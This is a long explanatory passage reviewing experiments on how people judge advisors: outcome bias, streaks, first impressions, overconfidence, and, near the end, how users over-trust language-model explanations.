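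Brownback and Kuhn suspected that luck was changing what people believed about the agent. They showed another 100 people one round of an agent's play and paid them for accurately guessing how many numbers that agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. A win raised the guess by 0.16 numbers, about a third of the 0.46 added by each number the agent had bought in that round. But luck affected the outsiders' punishments 1.4 times as much as one extra number did. So people think lucky agents are more generous, but this effect looks too small to explain the punishments. Some people may punish bad luck without thinking any worse of the agent.

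Agents understood the bias better than principals did. When agents could decide whether the principal saw the roll before choosing a punishment, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to show a win. Showing a win reduced the punishment by about $0.44. Advisors use the same tactic when they publicise their winning calls and keep quiet about the others.

Outcome bias could also change what advisors recommend. In a model by the economist Moritz Loewenfeld, people who judge by results can reward agents for choosing the option they themselves like least, if it is the most likely to pay more than the alternatives. Suppose fund A returns 10%, 20% or 30%, each equally likely, and fund B returns 9%, 19% or 29%. A is the better fund. But if B returns 19% whenever A returns 10%, 29% whenever A returns 20%, and 9% whenever A returns 30%, B does better two times out of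 three. A client who rewards advisors for beating the alternative will usually reward the one who picked B.

Another possible remedy is to convince clients that the advice was right. Bachmann (2018) tested this with students at the University of Zurich in *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* The Alliance for Lifetime Income describes the design in a summary for financial professionals, *Can Financial Professionals Help Clients Learn Better from the Outcomes of Past Decisions?* (2021). In each of four rounds, participants chose among four investments, and chance decided whether the payoff was high, neutral or low. One investment was better than the rest by a standard that most theories of rational choice accept. Some participants chose alone, while others had an advisor who recommended that investment and explained why it was best.

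The explanation did remove the bias from participants' ratings. Those with an advisor rated the advice and their own reasoning equally highly whatever the payoff, while those who chose alone rated their reasoning lower after a low payoff than after a neutral one. But low payoffs made both groups less willing to make the same choice again, and the drop was significantly larger in the group with an advisor, even though they still rated the advice as good. For judging how far people rely on an advisor, this willingness matters more than the ratings.

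Real advisors would probably find it harder still. Bachmann's advisor could demonstrate that one investment was best, which hardly anyone recommending shares can do.

Agreeing on a standard in advance doesn't stop people from judging advisors by results. In a laboratory experiment in Heidelberg, clients told an advisor which of five investment strategies they wanted, from very conservative to aggressive growth. They later saw how much the advisor had put at risk and whether a random draw had favoured the investment. Clients were more satisfied with advisors who had ignored the request and been lucky than with advisors who had followed it and been unlucky.

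### When the result is real evidence

All these experiments let the judge see the decision, but most clients see only the result. Results are then legitimate evidence, as Baron and Hershey accepted in their original paper. A bad result makes it more likely that the decision-maker knew of a serious risk or failed to look for one. They mention a 1984 study in which managers counted good results among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions, and say this is reasonable when the decision-maker knows things the judge doesn't.

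The same two researchers, Hershey and Baron, later argued in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) that research on judging by results had not shown that it was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". This is the fallacy of arguing that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must have happened too.

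When clients can't see how an advisor reached a recommendation, judging it by its result is an error only if they conclude more than the result supports. Suppose that one in ten of an advisor's recommendations is careless, and that careless recommendations lose money 60% of the time and careful ones 45%. By Bayes' rule, a loss raises the probability that the recommendation was careless from 10% to about 13%. A client is right to become that much more suspicious, but wrong to decide that the advice was probably careless.

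Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgment by results without settling whether it is a bias. They can, but if they leave that question open, a finding that clients drop advisors after losses doesn't show that the clients are making a mistake.

Few designs can measure the excess over the Bayesian amount. In Brownback and Kuhn's game and in the roulette gambles, the Bayesian amount is zero, so the whole effect is excess, as long as participants believed what they were told. The surgery cases come close to this, but leave more room for doubt about what the physician knew. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for results that differ almost entirely by luck, such as footballers' shots that hit the post and go either in or out. Studies that record only how people rate or reward someone whose decisions they can't see usually don't measure the excess, because they don't show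 what people believed before the result.

Such ratings can still be revealing when a good result should count against the decision-maker. In one experiment, clients first showed whether they preferred a low-risk or a high-risk gamble. Decision-makers who knew this preference then chose for them between two gambles with the same average payoff. The clients saw the payoff but not which gamble had been chosen. Very high and very low payoffs were both more likely under the high-risk gamble, so clients who wanted low risk should have treated a very high payoff as a sign that the decision-maker had ignored their preference. But both kinds of client gave nearly identical ratings. When they saw only their own results, the average rating was about 2.5 out of 7 for low payoffs, 4.6 for middling ones and 5.7 for high ones. The clients gave ratings but did not state their beliefs, so some may simply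 have been expressing pleasure at the money.

Measuring the excess properly requires knowing what people believe before and after they learn the result. Experimenters in Melbourne collected both beliefs from 282 participants in groups of three. The leader of each group chose between an expensive investment with a 75% chance of success and a cheap one with a 25% chance. The expensive one was better for the group, but the leader alone bore the cost. The other members, who never saw the choice, estimated how likely it was that the leader had chosen the expensive investment, and how likely they would think this was if the investment succeeded or if it failed.

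When the experimenters picked leaders at random, members started at 46% on average. A success is three times as likely with the expensive investment, so Bayes' rule takes someone at 46% to about 72% after a success and 22% after a failure. To compare members' answers with this standard, the experimenters fitted an equation of the form

log odds after = δ × (log odds before) + γ × (log of the ratio in Bayes' rule)

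with separate values of γ for success and failure. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has δ = 1 and γ = 1. A γ above 1 means that the person makes too much of the result, which is the excess in question.

The experimenters found that γ was close to 1 after failures, so leaders got about the right amount of blame. After successes it was below 1, so they got too little credit. The members who gave too little credit were mainly those who chose the cheap investment when it was their own turn to lead. These estimates leave out about a quarter of the participants, who often changed their beliefs in the wrong direction or never changed them.

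Members did, however, give too little weight to what they had believed before the result (their δ was below 1). Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and it pulls beliefs towards even odds. Someone with a high opinion of a leader would lose too much of it after one failure. In a field where few advisors have any skill, a client who gives too little weight to that fact could think too highly of an advisor after a success, even without reading too much into the success itself.

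## Experiments on streaks, recency and first impressions

Clients usually see several results before they decide whether to keep an advisor, so their opinion depends on how they combine results as well as how they react to each one. If an advisor's skill is fixed and the results are independent, their order doesn't matter under Bayes' rule, so two hits followed by two misses are as much evidence of skill as two misses followed by two hits. But people often care about the order. They may expect a run of hits to continue (the hot-hand belief), or give the most weight to the latest results (the recency effect) or to the earliest (the first-impression effect).

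### Buying predictions of a coin flip

A streak of correct predictions is the weakest evidence of expertise when nobody could have predicted the outcomes. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) had 378 undergraduates in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips.

Each student started with 300 tokens in Singapore or 100 in Thailand, and had to bet at least 10 on every flip. A correct bet paid double and a wrong one lost the stake. As in the 2024 experiment described earlier, the students supplied and flipped the coins, and each had five envelopes, one with a prediction for each flip. Before betting, a student could pay 10 tokens to open that round's envelope. Students who didn't pay opened it for free after the flip, so everyone learned whether the prediction had been right.

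The experimenters had split the predictions between heads and tails in the same way, but didn't say who had made them or how.

The main analysis excludes the 55 students who paid in the first round, before they had seen any record. Among the other 323, 9% of those whose first prediction was right paid for the second. The share paying rose to 17% after two correct predictions, 31% after three and 45% after four, though only 22 students had seen four. Among students with mixed records, only about 1% to 4% paid in any round.

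In each round, between 72% and 89% of buyers followed the prediction they had bought, and in the third and fifth rounds they staked roughly 50% more than other students. Students who did well on a test of probability were as likely to buy after a streak as those who did badly. When Powdthavee and Riyanto asked buyers for their reasons, one answered that the predictions "had been more successful than placing own bets". Students whose predictions had a mixed record gave better reasons for not buying, such as the randomness of coin tosses.

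However, most students never paid. The 323 students made 88 purchases in the last four rounds, so at least 235 bought nothing.

Buying a prediction after a streak of correct ones can be reasonable. The students knew that the coins were fair but not where the predictions came from, and some may have suspected a trick. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the envelopes are always right. Four correct predictions in a row are 16 times as likely if that is true as if the predictions are guesses, so seeing them raises the chance to about 14%. The next prediction would then have a 57% chance of being right, and paying 10 tokens for it would make sense for anyone planning to bet more than about 72. Powdthavee and Riyanto also suggest that some students may have paid to avoid regret, or to have something other than themselves to blame.

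### Telling people how the streak arose

In their 2024 replication with 750 students, Powdthavee and colleagues tested what happens when people know there is no trick. Before the first bet, they told one group of 200 how they had split the predictions and showed them a diagram of the method. They did not tell a control group of 187. In two other groups, the 10-point fee went to the charity CARE International, and one of these groups also learned the method.

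The table shows how many students paid or donated to see the next prediction after an unbroken run of correct ones.

| Correct predictions in a row | Paid, method secret | Paid, method disclosed | Donated, method secret | Donated, method disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 94 (16%) | 10 of 99 (10%) | 23 of 80 (29%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| 2 | 10 of 45 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
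| 3 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| 4 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Disclosure made no difference to purchases after two correct predictions and seems to have roughly halved them after three or four. But the numbers are tiny. If two of the four control students who bought after a run of four had not done so, the share of students buying would have been almost equal in the two paying groups.

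Powdthavee and colleagues conclude that disclosure reduced the effect of a streak to zero in the fourth round, which is more than their figures support. They compare students who had seen three correct predictions with control students who had seen a mixture. In the control group, the streak raised the chance of buying by 18 percentage points. For the disclosure group, the text of the paper gives an effect of −0.3 points, but its three terms add up to about 6 points, which matches the paper's regression results. The standard error is 6.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to as large as the control group's. The two groups' responses to a streak differed by an estimated 9 points, with a standard error of 11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Disclosure may well help, but showing this would take a much larger experiment.

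Demand for the predictions returned when students were asked for a donation. Belief in the predictions doesn't explain all of this, because people may be happy to give to charity anyway, and students with mixed records also donated more often than control students paid. But donations rose steeply with the length of the streak, even among students who knew how it had arisen. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. A good mood after a lucky run might also make people generous, but it wouldn't explain why donors then tended to bet on the outcome predicted in the envelope.

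Other studies have also found that people are drawn to lucky records. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a study by Huber, Kirchler and Stöckl in which people could let randomised "experts" bet for them on computer-generated coin flips, and tended to pick experts who had recently succeeded. They also cite research on a Chinese lottery whose players paid commission to copy the numbers chosen by previous winners.

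### From expecting a streak to end to expecting it to last

After two heads in a row, students in the first coin experiment were 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads, as though tails were due (the gambler's fallacy). But after a run of correct predictions in the envelopes, those who bought the next prediction mostly expected it to be correct too.

In 2010 the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos published a model that explains both reactions by one mistake, and Powdthavee and Riyanto built their experiment around it. In the model, each result combines ability and luck. People know that luck evens out in the long run but wrongly expect it to do so within a few results. Someone who thinks a fund manager is average therefore expects a loss after a run of wins. If the manager wins again, they are more surprised than they should be, because average managers have long runs more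 often than people realise, and so they raise their opinion of the manager's ability too far. Eventually their belief in the manager's ability outweighs their feeling that a loss is due, and they expect the streak to continue.

A simplified example shows the switch. Suppose one manager in ten is skilled and wins 70% of the time, while the rest win 50%. An investor wrongly believes that bad luck is more likely after a win, which lowers the chance of another win by 10 percentage points, to 60% for a skilled manager and 40% for an average one. After the first win, the investor correctly multiplies the odds that the manager is skilled by 1.4 (0.7 ÷ 0.5). Each later win should have the same effect, but the investor multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4).

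After one win, the investor gives the manager a 13% chance of being skilled and a 43% chance of winning again. After three wins, the investor still gives the manager only a 45% chance of another. After six, the investor puts the chance that the manager is skilled at 54%, when the correct figure is 46%, and for the first time thinks another win is more likely than not (51%).

Powdthavee and Riyanto applied the same idea to the envelopes with an equation for what a student believes about their hit rate:

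hit rate now = 0.5 + ρ × (previous hit rate − 0.5) + a random change

A student who is sure the predictions are worthless keeps assuming a hit rate of 0.5, but one who comes to believe that ρ is above zero expects success to carry over from one round to the next, and so has a reason to pay after a streak.

According to Powdthavee and Riyanto, the model applies only where people think skill might play a part, so it implies that nobody would pay for predictions of a fair coin. They see their results as evidence that the hot-hand belief extends to situations the model doesn't cover. But students who suspected a trick would still fit the model, because they would have thought the envelopes might contain real information.

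The 2024 experiment offers some evidence that people can switch from expecting a streak to end to expecting it to continue, even when betting on the coin itself. Students were 16 points less likely to bet on heads after two heads in a row, but 14 points more likely after four. However, only 74 students saw four heads in a row, and they came from a handful of sessions in which everyone watched the same flips.

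Long runs of failure also attracted some buyers in the first experiment. After four wrong predictions, 17% of students paid for the fifth, and they tended to bet against it. This makes sense if a source is reliably wrong, because betting against an advisor who is right 25% of the time works as well as following one who is right 75% of the time. Runs of failure had a weaker effect in the larger experiment.

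### Optimism about an advisor no better than chance

The coin experiments lasted only five rounds, so they can't show whether people would have given up on a worthless advisor after seeing more results. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, Leong and Zaki gave participants much longer records. Their first experiment began with a practice stage in which 26 people from the Stanford community predicted whether a fictitious share would rise or fall. The share tended to repeat its last move, so careful participants could do a little better than chance.

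Three advisors, each shown as a photograph, then predicted a second share. One was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%, but participants had to discover this for themselves. In each round they saw one advisor's face and bet for or against that advisor's next prediction before seeing it. They then saw the prediction and what the share did, and won or lost 10 points. They saw 36 results from each advisor.

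Participants learned who was better, betting on the 75% advisor 84% of the time and on the 25% advisor 23% of the time. But they bet on the chance-level advisor 67% of the time. In a final stage, they predicted a third share themselves after hearing one advisor's recommendation, and they followed the chance-level advisor 68% of the time.

These figures don't mean that participants thought this advisor was right two times in three, because anyone who thinks an advisor is right even 55% of the time would expect to earn the most by always betting on that advisor. When Leong and Zaki asked for estimates at the end, participants said on average that the chance-level advisor was right 58% of the time. Betting on this advisor cost participants nothing in the second stage, because bets for and against were equally likely to win. Following the advice in the final stage did cost them money, because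 it led them to neglect the share's own trend, which was a better guide.

Leong and Zaki explain the overestimate with two assumptions. The first is that participants began with favourable expectations. A starting belief that an advisor would be right about 60% of the time best fitted their bets. This belief alone can't explain the overestimate, because it had only about as much weight as six earlier results. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, 18 correct predictions out of 36 would have lowered it to about 51%.

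The second assumption is confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence that contradicts what one already believes. Let *a* be an advisor's possible accuracy and *m* the participant's current estimate of it. The probability of a miss is 1 − *a*, and a Bayesian would use that figure to judge how strongly a miss counts against the advisor. In Leong and Zaki's model, a participant whose estimate is above 0.5 instead uses

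(1 − b) × (1 − a) + b × a, where b = m − 0.5

In the model, the participant treats a miss partly as a hit, and does so more as the estimate rises. When the estimate is below 0.5, the participant discounts hits in the same way.

Suppose a participant with an estimate of 62% is wondering whether the advisor is right 75% of the time or only 50%. A hit multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 1.5. A miss should multiply them by 0.5, but with *b* at 0.12 it multiplies them by 0.62. One hit and one miss should cut the odds by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), but they cut them by only 7% (1.5 × 0.62 = 0.93). If the participant's estimate is above two-thirds, a hit and a miss together raise the odds, so the participant can take an equal number of hits and misses as further evidence of skill.

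The model with confirmation bias described 19 of the 26 participants better than the Bayesian model. Its advantage was fairly small. On average, it gave a probability of 0.65 to the bets participants made, compared with 0.62 for the Bayesian model and 0.5 for guessing. The models differed most clearly in simulations of the chance-level advisor. After 20 results, the Bayesian model bet for and against this advisor equally often, while the model with confirmation bias still favoured the advisor, as participants did.

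### Changing what people expect

Leong and Zaki's second experiment helps to rule out the possibility that participants simply had a habit of betting "for", whatever they believed about the advisor. The researchers gave 30 new participants star ratings for four advisors and said that the ratings reflected past performance. The four-star advisor was right 75% of the time and the one-star advisor 25%. The three-star and two-star advisors were both right exactly half the time, so any difference in how participants treated these two had to come from the ratings.

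Over 28 results for each advisor, participants bet on the three-star advisor 76% of the time and on the two-star advisor 42%. They later followed the three-star advisor's advice 74% of the time and the two-star advisor's 48%. In the end, they estimated the three-star advisor's accuracy at 57% and the two-star advisor's at 50%. So lower expectations removed the optimism. The two advisors were equally good, so a habit of betting "for" can't explain why the optimism disappeared for only one of them.

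It is less certain whether this also shows confirmation bias. Participants didn't know how many past predictions the star ratings were based on. Someone who thought three stars summarised hundreds of results would be right to keep a good opinion through 28 more. The model with confirmation bias did fit 27 of the 30 participants better than the Bayesian one. But Leong and Zaki's fitting method favoured moderately weak starting beliefs, which may have made it hard for the Bayesian model to represent people who simply trusted the ratings a lot.

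Their third experiment tested whether customers' ratings could correct the bias. Eighty-six online participants saw 20 results from each of three advisors, who were again right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. The participants bet on the chance-level advisor 58% of the time. They then rated the advisors from one to five stars, giving averages of 3.95, 2.97 and 1.98. Another 92 people, who saw these averages before doing the same task, bet on the chance-level advisor 65% of the time. In the model, their starting estimate of this advisor's accuracy was 63%.

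Leong and Zaki conclude that the ratings spread and exaggerated the optimism. The ratings clearly didn't remove it, but the evidence that they increased it is weak. The uncertainty ranges around 58% and 65% overlap, and the second group's final rating of the chance-level advisor, 2.68 stars, was lower than the first group's. A starting estimate of 63% is also close to what people in the first experiment seem to have assumed without any ratings.

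The average of 2.97 stars is almost exactly the middle of the scale, a reasonable score for an advisor who is right half the time. But people may read three stars as a sign of some skill. In a later article for a general audience, Leong recommended publishing numerical records of advisors' performance instead of relying on general impressions. A 50% hit rate on yes/no questions is harder to misread than three stars, though a short record would still be weak evidence.

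### When the first impression lasts

An unbroken run of correct predictions includes both early and late successes, so the coin experiments can't show whether early or late results matter more. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the amount of good and bad advice the same and change only the order.

*Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014) reports an online experiment with 1,274 people. Participants watched videos in which two actors, playing financial advisers, gave opposite recommendations on paying off debt, diversifying investments, choosing between index funds with different fees, and combining retirement accounts. Only one recommendation in each pair was correct. After each pair, participants chose which recommendation they would follow, and each correct choice earned them an entry in a prize draw.

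In one version, one adviser gave bad advice on the first two topics and good advice on the last two, while the other did the reverse. In other versions, good and bad advice alternated, or one adviser gave only good advice. The experimenters also varied the order of the topics, the advisers' age and sex, and whether the words "Certified Financial Planner" appeared beside an adviser's name. Participants didn't learn which recommendations were correct until the end.

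The published version, *First Impressions Matter*, reports that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. If an adviser agreed with a client on an easy question early on, the client saw the adviser as more trustworthy and competent, and was more likely to accept the adviser's recommendations on later, harder questions. People also relied on the professional credential when they couldn't tell which advice was better.

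An adviser could exploit this by starting with questions whose answers the client already knows. Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, said in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that the experiment shows advisers could manipulate clients this way, not that they do. Misplaced trust is common, though. Agnew and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80% of people who reported on a meeting with an adviser said they trusted that adviser, but only 5% had received good advice.

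The same team (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) offered an explanation in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, a follow-up experiment that used the same videos. They adopted a model by Fryer and colleagues in which people form an opinion after each piece of advice instead of considering all of it together. When the advice is clear, people update their opinion by Bayes' rule. When it is too unclear to judge, they count it as good if they already think the adviser is probably good, and as bad if they think the adviser is probably bad, whereas a Bayesian would ignore it.

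Suppose a client initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and understands only one of the four subjects the adviser covers. Good advisers are right 75% of the time and bad ones 25%, so advice the client can see is right triples the odds that the adviser is good. If the clear subject comes first and the adviser gets it right, the client's belief that the adviser is good rises to 75%. The client then counts the three unclear recommendations as good too, which raises the belief to 99%. If the adviser gets the first subject wrong, the client counts the unclear recommendations as bad, and the belief falls to about 1%. If the clear subject comes last, the unclear advice leaves the belief at 50%, and a correct answer then raises it only to 75%.

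Almost two-thirds of participants made choices that fitted this model. Each person saw only four pairs of recommendations, so the choices are weak evidence of how any one person was thinking, but they fit the finding that early advice on easy subjects affects how people judge later advice on hard ones.

### When the latest result counts most

A simple rule for learning from results produces the opposite effect, in which later results count more. Suppose a client starts with an estimate of 50% and moves it 30% of the way towards each new result, counting a hit as 100% and a miss as 0%. After two hits and then two misses, the estimate is 37%. After two misses and then two hits, it is 63%. Giving recent results more weight makes sense when an advisor's skill may have changed, but not when it is fixed.

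The first coin experiment provides weak evidence of a recency effect. In the fourth and fifth rounds, students who had just bought a prediction and lost their bet were roughly 50 percentage points less likely to buy again than those who had bought one and won. There was little sign of this in the third round. The evidence is weak because few students were buying at that point, and because a failure can put people off by ending a perfect record as well as by being recent.

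Clearer feedback may partly explain why the coin-flip buyers gave up so quickly while first impressions of the video advisers lasted. A student who followed an envelope's prediction and lost knew at once that the prediction was wrong. Someone listening to advice about fund fees may not have been able to tell good advice from bad, and could interpret it to fit an opinion they already held. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show when recency outweighs first impressions.

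Investment results show whether a fund lost money but not why, so clients can treat a loss as proof that they were right to distrust the manager, or put it down to chance if they admire the manager. Recent results and first impressions can also affect the same judgment. Both of Leong and Zaki's models allowed for people giving recent results more weight, but the one that fitted better also included confirmation bias, which let participants keep a favourable first opinion through dozens of results that should have changed it.

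## Experiments on confidence, fluency and agreement as signs of expertise

Clients often have to choose an advisor before seeing many results, or after seeing results that could easily be luck. They can still notice how sure the advisor sounds, how well the advisor explains things, and whether the advisor agrees with them. These cues can be real signs of expertise, since people who know a subject well are often surer and clearer about it. But an advisor can also show any of these cues without knowing much.

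### Preferring the overconfident advisor

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisors who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated. The other leaned the same way on every stock but gave more extreme probabilities, such as 80% where the first said 65%, so both were right on 18 of 24 stocks. About two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. The advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students and, in one experiment, how many correct calls the students thought each advisor had made.

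Brier scores, where lower is better, show why this mistake is easy to make. Suppose the moderate advisor always says 75%, the overconfident advisor always says 90%, and both are right on the same 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident advisor scores better when they are right (0.01 against 0.06), and the moderate advisor scores better when they are wrong (0.56 against 0.81). The moderate advisor has the better average (0.19 against 0.21), but a student who compared them one stock at a time would have seen the overconfident advisor score better on 18 of the 24 stocks.

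### When people can check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether people stop trusting confident advisors who turn out to be wrong. Students estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win prizes for accuracy. A fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen full-body photographs, then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, and the students could revise their estimates. Some advisors were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Each was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row.

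The second experiment had 377 participants. After each photograph, some students learned how accurate the advisor had been, others never learned, and a third group could find out by giving up one of their lottery tickets for the prize. The table shows how far students moved towards the advice.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unsure advisor | Could the gap be chance? |
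|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes (p = 0.20) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Unlikely (p = 0.003) |
| Costs one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Unlikely (p = 0.01) |

When feedback was free, students mostly followed the advisors who were right. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisors who were confident and wrong, averaging 2.39, compared with 2.98 for those who were unsure and wrong. Without feedback, they rated confident advisors as more credible regardless of accuracy. When feedback cost a ticket, confidence had no clear effect on the ratings, but students still followed confident advisors more. So people may do what a confident advisor suggests while saying they are reserving judgment about that advisor.

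Confidence also discouraged students from checking. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Among students who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisors and 0.42 for unsure ones, but it was almost the same for both among students who did. But students chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

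### Why noise protects advisors who overclaim

Very little feedback was enough to expose the overconfident advisors in this experiment. An advisor who is right 30% of the time misses 14 times as often as one who is right 95% of the time (70% versus 5%), so a single miss multiplies by 14 the odds that a "95% sure" advisor is really the weaker one.

A confident miss is much weaker evidence of overclaiming in a noisy field. Suppose a tipster claims to be 70% sure of every pick but is right only 55% of the time. A client who starts out 50% sure that the tipster is overclaiming should be only 60% sure after a miss, and 44% sure after a hit. The client would need about 46 results, on average, to reach ten-to-one odds that the tipster is overclaiming. The tipster can blame any single miss on luck, and has a 27% chance of getting at least seven of the first ten picks right, which would seem to justify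 the claim.

People may misjudge advisers even with a long record to go on, because they don't seem to adjust well for overconfidence. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two fictional advisers decide which of two images contained a particular alien. They saw each adviser's confidence and the right answer 120 times, with a summary of accuracy and average confidence every 30 trials. They then had to bet without seeing the images, relying only on the advisers, who now always disagreed.

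Participants adjusted well for differences in advisers' accuracy, but not for differences in calibration. When two advisers were equally confident on average but one was more accurate, participants followed the more accurate one even when it was up to about 13 percentage points less sure, close to the ideal of 15. When one adviser was well calibrated and the other was equally accurate but overconfident, they should have discounted the overconfident adviser's confidence by about 15 points. On average they didn't discount it at all, although individuals varied a lot. When the other adviser was equally accurate but underconfident, they should have adjusted its confidence upward, but they slightly favoured the calibrated adviser instead, and 77% said they would choose the calibrated adviser for a similar task.

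People judge an advisor's expertise better when the advisor's confidence rises and falls with accuracy. In Pescetelli and Yeung's dot-counting experiment, all four advisors sounded sure equally often, but two of them were always right when they sounded sure. Participants rated these two as more competent and followed them more. It may be easier to notice that an advisor is reliable when sure than to work out that someone's "90%" should usually be read as 75%.

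### Accepting honest uncertainty

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, in which people objected to unsure advisors more than to uncertain advice. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. Given a direct choice, more participants picked an advisor who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes, as an exception, that participants disliked it when advisors who seemed confident added a "probably".

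In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people act on uncertain advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports scores. In one study, people guessed the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether their own guess or the model's would decide their bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range were more likely to follow the advice, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Telling participants how well the model had done in the past didn't change this.

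A range may make an advisor more believable to people who know that scores are hard to predict. It also lets them see when their own guess is far off. But the ranges came from real data, and participants chose between the advice and their own guess, so the result doesn't show that an honest advisor would beat an overconfident rival.

These results are compatible with Price and Stone's. An advisor who says 80% admits some uncertainty, so people can reject false certainty and still prefer that advisor to one who says 65%. If the true figure is 65%, the advisor who says 80% is overconfident but benefits from sounding precise and modest.

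Some people distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation made certainty reasonable. Their suspicion makes sense in a noisy field. If the best tipsters are right 60% of the time, anyone who claims to be 95% sure is overclaiming, and a client can know this before seeing any results.

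Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. This is a sensible cue, because an advisor who can tell easy questions from hard ones should be more confident about the easy ones. However, an advisor could look just as discerning by varying their stated confidence at random.

### Good news, and why advisors overclaim

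People also prefer advisors who tell them what they hope to hear. In *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, Stavrova and Evans (2019) asked 144 people to imagine owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast sales. One analyst was 80% certain and the other 76%. When the more certain analyst predicted 5% growth and the other 1%, participants leaned towards the more certain one, with an average rating of 6.6 on a scale where 5 meant no preference and 9 meant the strongest preference for that analyst. When the more certain analyst predicted 1% and the other 5%, the average fell to 5.3, which was not clearly different from no preference.

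This shows that optimism matters, but not how it compares with confidence in general, because the analysts' confidence differed by only four points while one predicted five times as much growth as the other. Participants were also judging forecasts for an imaginary business, with no money at stake.

In later experiments, participants who played the analysts chose forecasting methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable results. They also overestimated how much clients preferred optimism to confidence. Some analysts may therefore give up accuracy to please clients who would have accepted a less optimistic forecast.

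Competition gives advisors another reason to exaggerate. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, participants tried to sell their advice. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them make sales, and they became more overconfident when they competed with other sellers. Gaertig and Simmons cite work by Van Zant and others suggesting that advisors exaggerate partly to make a good impression. An advisor who states honest probabilities may therefore lose clients to one who doesn't, long before anyone can tell from the results which of them was better calibrated.

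### Fluency and explanations

Fluency can mean that advice is easy to read, that it is long and detailed, or that the advisor delivers it smoothly. These need separate tests, because a longer explanation may also contain more information.

Goldman thought a novice should give smooth delivery little weight. Sah and colleagues excluded delivery from their experiments by presenting all advice in writing. They cite a study by Van Swol and Sniezek in which people met their advisors face to face but were still influenced most by the confidence the advisors expressed in writing. A smooth manner may therefore matter less than a high stated probability, although this is only one study.

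Length matters more with AI systems, because a language model can produce a detailed explanation for any answer, right or wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanation of its reasoning. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance.

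Explanations can also be useful. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. A good explanation can give people reasons they would not have thought of, so they aren't always wrong to feel more confident after reading one.

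Seeing only an advisor's answer can make people too confident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people revised their own answers after seeing a language model's. They became more accurate, but their confidence rose by 4.2 percentage points more than their accuracy did, and by 7.6 points more than their accuracy if they also saw how confident the model was.

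It is harder to say how much ease of reading contributes. Language models usually write clearly whether they are right or wrong, so clear prose is poor evidence that an answer is correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers with no explanation or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the correct ones. They were also more confident after reading a wrong answer and spent less time on it. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so they don't expect wrong answers to be more convincing in general.

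These comparisons show that AI answers and explanations can raise confidence more than accuracy. Because none of them changed only the wording or only the length, they don't show whether readers were responding to the style, the number of words or the arguments.

### Using agreement to judge accuracy

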